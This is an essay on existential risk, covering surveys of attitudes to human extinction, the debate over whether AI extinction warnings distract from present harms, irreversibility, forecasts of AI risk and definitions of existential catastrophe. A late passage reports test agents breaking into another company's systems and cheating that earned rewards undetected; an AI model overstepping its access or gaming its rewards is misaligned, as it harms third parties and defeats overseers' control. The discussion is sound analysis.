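Schubert and colleagues give two main reasons for the low figures in the top row. People focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and they tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions should weaken the first tendency, and the reminder should weaken the second. In Britain, all three roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the sterility version raised it by only ten percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

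The zebra result has another possible explanation. People are used to thinking of wild animals as species to conserve and of humans as individuals with families, so they may value the two differently even when they feel equally calm about both.

Describing a very good future had the largest effect, and Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care how good the future will be. They are probably right, but participants in this version also read that humanity would return to its original size after the 80% catastrophe, while those given the reminder read only that recovery was possible. Some of the difference between 50% and 77% may therefore come from certainty about recovery, which Parfit's comparison also depends on.

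The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. In the plain version, they made up 17% of the British participants and about a third of the students. Some of them may have thought living through the collapse of civilization would be worse than dying in it. With everyone included, the British figure for the plain version falls from 23% to 19%.

### Bad and fairly likely, but not the top priority

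People could think extinction is very bad and still want governments to deal with other things first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined this in five online studies between July 2022 and March 2024. Four of the studies had 2,004 American participants in total, and the fifth had 143 Chinese participants.

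Three of the studies asked whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. Between 66% and 70% of participants said bad, 7% to 9% said good, and the rest said neither. In 2019, 78% said bad, but that question offered only "bad" and "not bad", so the results are hard to compare exactly.

Participants also estimated the probability of extinction this century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, a difference that could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues then asked how high the probability would have to be for preventing extinction to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that they did not think extinction was likely enough to make preventing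 it the highest priority.

In the same American study, however, 63% agreed outright that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. At least a third of the participants must therefore have agreed with that statement and also set a threshold above their own estimate. The median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, and guessed that it currently spends 2%.

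Extinction did much worse when people had to choose between issues. In the 2024 study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8). Preventing extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3, behind healthcare (2.6), poverty (2.8), education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But participants disagreed widely. The standard deviation was 2.7, compared with the 2.3 expected if people had ranked extinction at random, so many participants must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

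Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of raising the priority people give to extinction. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, to make the scale of extinction more obvious. This lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how people would divide resources between extinction and five other issues. In another experiment, with 568 people, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value and doing practice problems. Their priorities didn't change either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, so the training may have made them less worried.

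Both experiments measured priorities on a scale from −3 (favour the other issue) to +3 (favour preventing extinction). The untrained group in the second experiment averaged −0.7, while the comparison group in the first averaged +0.5. The two samples came from the same online platform two months apart, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Participants in the two experiments answered different questions beforehand, which may be enough to explain the gap. Whatever the cause, it is hard to treat any single number as the public's view of how much extinction matters.

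Both sets of studies found that most people think extinction is bad and want to prevent it, but they conflict on how preventing it compares with ordinary spending. In 2019, Americans leaned towards funding extinction prevention over areas such as education and healthcare (an average of 5.4 out of 7), whereas the 2024 ranking put both of those areas well above it. Schubert and colleagues had suggested that governments might spend little on existential risk partly because people don't see extinction as uniquely bad. The city experiment makes this less convincing, since reminding people of the stakes changed their thresholds but not their priorities. Coleman and colleagues did not repeat Parfit's comparison, so their work does not directly test the 2019 result on that point.

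A more recent poll about AI shows the same gap between what people believe and what they prioritize. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can be worried about extinction and still name the cost of living and healthcare as their top two issues.

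### What public opinion can settle

None of this shows how bad extinction would be. Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, so a survey confirming that prediction does not refute his argument. The 86% agreement among people committed to reducing existential risk also gives his argument little support, because they had already chosen this cause and many had presumably read Parfit or Bostrom.

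Schubert and colleagues suggest that the public might agree with Parfit after more careful thought. Besides the effect of the reminder, they found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But half of the British and 61% of the Americans who saw the reminder still did not find it uniquely bad. The reminder was also one-sided, because nobody read an equally explicit reminder of the victims or of the suffering a long future might contain.

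Surveys are more useful for finding out which premises people doubt. The 183 Americans in the first study were close to neutral on Bostrom's assumption that adding happy people makes the world better, averaging 4.5 out of 7. They also expected the future to be only about as good as the present. When respondents were told to assume recovery and a wonderful future, two-thirds or more reached Parfit's conclusion. Many people who reject the conclusion may therefore accept the reasoning but doubt its assumptions about the future.

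Public preferences also matter directly for some policies, such as the refuges that Shulman and Thornley would fund according to citizens' willingness to pay. The participants' answer of 11% of the world's income would pay for a great many refuges, but they did not have to say what they would cut, so a government would need to ask about the cost as well.

The surveys also omit much of the existential category. Researchers asked mainly about extinction and did not ask whether permanent disempowerment or a tyranny that can never end would be just as bad.

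### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Some critics accept that extinction would be terrible but think that talking about it does damage now. If a severity scale puts extinction in a class of its own, people may neglect the lower-ranked harms, which are already happening. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, two of the best-known proponents of this view, argue in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* that research and policy should concentrate on stopping people from using the technology to hurt others. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called extinction narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

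Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains how the distraction might work. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a society can end up focusing on one subject and neglecting others.

Other critics think the distraction suits AI companies. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about danger to humanity draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. After Coxon's resignation, Marcus argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI was already doing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made the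 situation worse.

How much attention extinction deserves depends largely on how likely it is. Noema's essay treats extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely, and if that is right, almost any attention to it takes attention away from something more useful. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would say the attention is justified. But researchers don't need to agree on the odds to test whether warnings reduce concern about present harms.

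*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three.

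The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, whereas distraction would have lowered them. The third experiment gave only weak support for a rise. In every group in that experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

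One result did fit the critics' prediction. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses, this result just missed statistical significance (P = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The reported P-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a drop of up to about 0.2 points remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

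The experiments are less good at measuring attention. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, since a high rating for one didn't require a lower rating for the other. Space on a newspaper's front page is limited, however, and a reader may still think bias is serious while reading only about extinction. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of coverage.

The wave of warnings in September 2026 exposed the public to much more talk of extinction. By the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%). CBS News' *Will AI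 harm humans?* (2026) also found that worry about jobs was still widespread during the debate. These polls give no sign that fear of extinction had replaced everyday worries, but they have no control group, and a question about daily life would not detect a fall in concern about one particular harm, such as biased hiring.

Extinction warnings may be less persuasive than critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they measured which messages worked, not whether one displaced another. They also ran the test before Coxon's post reached its very large audience.

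### Money, laws and research

Critics worry about institutions as well as public opinion. A foundation that gives a grant to one group can't give the same money to another, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the political agenda. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

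The early record on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction warnings and since revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. The UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later was closer to what critics had feared. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down those harms and thought other national and international bodies were better placed to handle them. That division may be sensible, but it left present harms with less of the agenda at a prominent meeting.

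Funding for work on present harms did not collapse. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms. But interest of every kind in AI was growing quickly at the time, so these groups might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction. To test that, researchers would need to track funders' budgets and compare what groups working on present harms received with an estimate of what they would have received without the talk of extinction. That is much harder than running an experiment in which people read headlines.

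## The argument from irreversibility

A second argument for treating existential risk separately is that precautions against it have to work the first time. People usually make a dangerous technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why, and changing it, but nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe. Unlike the argument from the lost future, this argument doesn't depend on how many people might live later or how much their lives count.

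Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humanity could not deal with existential risks by trial and error. People who care only about the living have as much reason to accept this argument as anyone else. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting this risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

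### How accidents make technology safer

In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in commercial service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. Britain grounded the fleet, and the navy recovered wreckage from the seabed. Engineers then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split. They found that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin around its windows and other openings, and manufacturers changed how they designed and tested airliners.

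Medicine has improved in a similar way. Doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. In 1961 physicians in Germany and Australia traced the defects to the drug. Its manufacturer withdrew it, and the US Congress tightened the rules on drug testing the following year.

In both cases people died, but others survived to learn from what happened. The table compares the steps in an air accident with what would happen after two kinds of existential catastrophe.

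| Step | Airliner crash | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage | Airlines ground similar aircraft | Everyone is dead | People cannot regain control |
| Find the cause | Investigators study the wreckage | Nobody is left to investigate | People may know exactly what went wrong |
| Fix the fault | Regulators order a new design | Nobody is left to fix it | People lack the power to fix it |
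| Try again | Later flights test the new design | There is no second attempt | There is no second attempt |

Disempowerment differs from extinction because the survivors might understand their mistake and still be unable to correct it. The argument from irreversibility therefore covers Bostrom's whole category of existential risk, including outcomes that kill nobody.

If people cannot learn from a failure after it happens, they have to find the fault, fix it and check the fix beforehand. This favours caution, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction later. But caution can also cause irreversible harm. If slowing AI delays a cancer treatment by five years, people will die waiting for it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to accept some delay, but it doesn't determine how much.

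### Estimating something that has never happened

Analysts can calculate the rate of air crashes by dividing crashes by flights, but they can't calculate a rate for human extinction this way. Anyone who tries belongs to a species that has survived so far, so they would find no past human extinctions whether the danger had been small or large.

This problem once affected a real safety review. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a gap in this reasoning. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, the only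 people able to investigate would be on a planet that had escaped by luck, so the Earth's survival is not enough to show that the collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years with a flawed argument for its safety.

Scientists can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has no track record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give asteroid impacts as an example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate from them how often a much larger one should occur.

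A 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety used another method. It divided a catastrophic accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. They think advanced AI does not meet that condition, because it has general abilities and operates in open-ended environments. Their review, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on how to model the risks.

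### Allowing for mistakes in the analysis

Ord and colleagues point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. The actual probability also depends on what happens if it is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|sound)P(sound) + P(X|flawed)P(flawed)

Here X is the catastrophe, and P(X|flawed) is the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis contains a serious mistake. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The report has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 100. Then:

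P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

The result is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken, so refining its calculation would make hardly any difference. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the risk is one in 1,000 if the report is flawed, and get about one in a million.

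The chance that the report contains a serious error is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

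The main analysis of the New York collider put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The same reasoning applies to the Large Hadron Collider. Even if its safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require the risk of destroying the Earth to be below 0.15% if the argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

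One objection is that this would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Independent arguments also strengthen the case that something is safe, because they would all have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. The physicists who studied black holes at the Geneva collider argued that they would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

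The formula matters most when the original estimate is tiny. If someone puts the risk from AI at 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake changes the answer by less than 0.1 percentage points. The correction lowers very high estimates instead of raising them. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance of extinction, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall probability is then 68%.

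### How far the estimates diverge

The most elaborate attempt to estimate extinction risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political and economic events, exchanged arguments and won prizes for good ones. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the main question was how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given date.

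In 2023, AI researchers answered a broader question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date set. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

In May and June 2026, a newer panel of AI experts considered a less severe outcome. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports their estimates in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks by probability and severity.

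The statements of September 2026 were much less formal. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade was a personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Coxon gave no probability, but L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

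| Who and when | Event caused by AI | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2030 | 0.0001% |
| | | 2050 | 0.03% |
| | | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2030 | 0.02% |
| | | 2050 | 1.1% |
| | | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
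| AI experts, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |

The group figures are medians. Hubinger's estimate is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for 2050, even though it covers a shorter period and starts later. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further, telling Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thought everyone dying was the most likely outcome. Grey and Segerie list individual estimates from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, and caution that people mean different things by "doom".

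Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. When an audience at a Harvard event in 2026 answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, the median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend an event on the subject are probably more worried than most.

Disagreement about how soon AI will become very capable explains only part of the gap between forecasters. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI able to replace human labour cheaply, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The two groups still disagreed about what such systems would do, and their medians differed by a factor of six.

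Both groups underestimated AI progress. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 predictions whose outcomes were known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The experts' better forecast on this question gives little reason to trust their higher estimates of extinction risk, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on existential risk.

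The mistakes cast doubt on the superforecasters' figure of one in a million for extinction by 2030. If their reasoning had one chance in 100 of being seriously flawed, and the risk in that case was one in 1,000, the model-error formula would raise the figure to about 11 in a million. This fairly modest allowance for error would make the estimate 11 times higher, although it would still be very low, and some forecasters may already have allowed for their own mistakes.

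### Whether these numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not rely on any of these figures. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think those cases help predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

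A thought experiment shows why a track record can't, in practice, reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million predictions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

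The scoring rule that needs 100 million predictions also infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. An uncertain forecaster who wants a good score therefore has an incentive to report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection also raises estimates, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

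Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, the ban would impose real burdens, and they think the people bearing them deserve a better explanation than a number based on experts' intuitions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the related argument in Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction after the event, although researchers can test some of the claims behind it, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down.

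The model-error formula does not answer these objections. It shows that tiny estimates deserve suspicion, but someone still has to choose the probability of a flaw and the risk if there is one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can supply those figures for itself. In the worked example, lowering the assumed risk under a flawed report from one in 100 to one in 1,000 made the answer ten times smaller, and there was no good evidence for either value.

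The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records but weaken their suggestion that anyone who must use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

*Big bang, low bar* replies with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986. Engineers had warned that the seals in its booster rockets might fail in cold weather, but they had no large trials from which to estimate a reliable probability. People who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that lets AI development continue is accepting some risk, whether or not it estimates how much.

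Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on their essay pointed out that this claim is uncertain too, since it is hard to know whether restrictions would increase a risk that nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. Someone persuaded by irreversibility would place at least part of it on the developers, since a mistaken restriction is usually easier to reverse than an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 10% estimate of existential risk is not a measurement like a crash rate, but a lack of good evidence for that estimate is not evidence that the risk is negligible.

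### What smaller failures can teach

People can learn about the worst outcome without suffering it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link between their capitals to help prevent nuclear war.

Smaller AI disasters will probably serve as warnings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%. Some participants expected such events to lead to new protections before any AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

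In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That November, two writers argued in Breakthrough Journal that such incidents are useful. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, and the agents were working on impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment. The writers compared this kind of testing to test flights, where pilots push a prototype to its limits so that engineers can find its faults before passengers board.

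The comparison is helpful, but a prototype that crashes seldom harms anyone except its crew and the people underneath it. The agents reached another company's systems during a test that was supposed to be contained. If a future system could overpower the people testing it, the test itself might cause the catastrophe. Lessons from weaker systems may also stop applying as AI becomes more capable. Hubinger thinks researchers have no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control, according to Financial Express.

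A warning also helps only if people notice it and act. The Breakthrough Journal writers acknowledge that some of the agents' cheating went undetected during training and earned rewards, which made further cheating more likely. Even a disaster that everyone notices may not prevent the next one. NASA redesigned the shuttle's boosters after Challenger, but 17 years later it lost Columbia to falling foam, a different problem that it had seen on earlier flights.

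It is unclear what evidence would bring the two sides together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk with 11 who were worried about it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the questions most likely to change the sceptics' minds concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Those most likely to change the worried group's minds were mostly about progress in controlling AI. The sceptics may therefore change their minds only after fairly alarming evidence, which might arrive too late to be useful.

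Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A death is irreversible for the person who dies, while a civilization might recover from a collapse in a century or in ten thousand years. The survivors of a full-scale nuclear war would learn a great deal from it, but the harm would be far too great to justify learning that way. The case for getting things right the first time therefore also applies to many disasters that humanity would survive. Extinction is the clearest case in which people can't learn from failure, because nobody would be left. If people lost control of AI gradually, they might have many chances to change course without knowing which was the last.

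### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. These policies would strengthen society's ability to absorb and recover from harm caused by dangers people already understand, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case for such resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that forbidding every trial until someone proves it safe also prevents discoveries that would reduce existing dangers. On this view, excessive caution about AI could leave people more exposed to disease and other threats.

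Wildavsky's approach works only while society can survive its mistakes. By definition, humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, but resilience might keep a smaller disaster from becoming one. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, good protective equipment and rapid vaccine production could save enough people to rebuild. Those defences would be less reliable against a superintelligent system that was trying to defeat them.

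Governments can build resilience without first agreeing on the probabilities. Better pandemic defences would be worth paying for at any of the estimates in the table, because pandemics also happen without AI. Halting AI development would cost far more, and whether it was worthwhile could well depend on whether the risk was closer to 0.03% or 10%.

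## Where catastrophe ends and existential catastrophe begins

The arguments from the lost future and from irreversibility both assume that people can tell an existential catastrophe from a disaster that humanity would recover from. Extinction is easy to classify, but the rest of the category is harder to define. Benthall (2026) complained about this in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, during the debate of that September. The AI researcher Samuel Marks had written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.

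In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023), a philosopher at Oxford, proposes a series of definitions of the term, looks for a case that each one gets wrong, and revises the definition to fix it.

### From extinction to lost value

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, is too broad. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. If people lasted as long as physics allowed, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The definition would also count humanity's evolution into a new species, which Bostrom deliberately left out.

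Greaves therefore adds the word "premature" and replaces the human species with intelligent, sentient life, meaning life that can think and feel. The definition should not require this life to survive on Earth, because people might leave a ruined planet and live well elsewhere. It should also not count unrelated aliens, because their survival would not make up for the loss of everyone descended from life here. The improved definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, which is close to the first half of Bostrom's.

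Some disasters that leave survivors seem about as bad as human extinction, and Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world and make most future lives miserable. Extreme climate change might permanently and massively reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

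Greaves's solution is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone survives. This answers Benthall's question in principle, but it works only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. People who doubt this, such as those who prioritize reducing suffering, would need a different benchmark, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

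### A takeover that nobody knows to be permanent

An existential catastrophe can be defined by what actually happens, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

Suppose AI helps a totalitarian regime take over the world, and the regime looks almost certain to last forever. People living under it would naturally call the takeover an existential catastrophe, but they could not be sure. If the regime fell after thirty years and humanity recovered, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this ruins the definition. A government could still work to prevent such a takeover, because it would very probably be an existential catastrophe.

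She finds another case odder. Someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom, and a century later one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent world dictatorship. The good deed counts as an existential catastrophe because it brought about the loss.

Counting only the harm that belongs to the event itself, such as the drownings in a tsunami, would avoid this, but it would also exclude almost everything the concept is meant to cover, because most of the harm from an existential catastrophe comes in the centuries after it. The alternative is to count only losses that somebody could reasonably have predicted, but then it is simpler to define the catastrophe by expected value.

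### Counting the chance of recovery

Greaves prefers this approach. Let B be the expected value of humanity's future before an event, A the expected value given the event, and X the expected value if humanity went extinct at once. The event is an existential catastrophe if:

(B − A) / (B − X) > α

Here α is some large fraction. She suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

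Her example is a world dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of about 1% that people will overthrow it. Suppose B is 100, X is 0, and the future is worth 5 if the regime lasts and 100 if it falls. Then A is (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 5), or about 6, so the takeover destroys 94% of the future's expected value. That makes it an existential catastrophe on either threshold, and people can classify it as one on the day it happens.

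With the same figures, a regime with a 20% chance of falling would destroy 76% of the expected value, which makes the takeover an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. If the chance of falling is 50%, the loss is 47.5% and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The boundary of the category therefore depends on how likely recovery is and on the choice of the threshold α, which no fact about the world determines.

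If the good outcome happens despite its 1% chance, Greaves would say that an existential catastrophe happened, then an "existential eucatastrophe". Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested this term for an event that raises the expected value of the future by a comparably large amount.

Expected value can also mislead when an event reveals a catastrophe without causing it. For example, a dictatorship might secretly use AI to make itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they learn the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, so the discovery looks like the catastrophe even though the catastrophe had already happened. The solution is to consider only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe. Greaves makes this distinction using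 counterfactual imaging, a technical tool from decision theory.

She also considers using objective chances in place of anyone's evidence. An example is the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". On this version, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value of the future drops by a large enough fraction from one to the other. The secret takeover then counts as an existential catastrophe from the start, whatever its subjects believe. But chemistry, psychology and political science might each give different chances, and it isn't obvious which chances to use.

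### What "potential" adds

Most writers, including Bostrom and Ord, define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves tries three readings of that word.

If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would destroy none of it. Hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, and that 1% chance leaves the best possible future as good as before.

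Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. This excludes many of the cases people worry about, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe partly because humanity would not act wisely. The remaining reading is expected value, which makes the two definitions equivalent. She thinks it is less confusing to say "expected value" from the start.

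Bostrom's definition usefully requires the loss of potential to be permanent, which the formula does not. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal. With enough victims, the loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, but the future after 2200 would be as good as ever. To exclude such cases, her preferred definition requires that the lost share of humanity's expected value be large and permanent.

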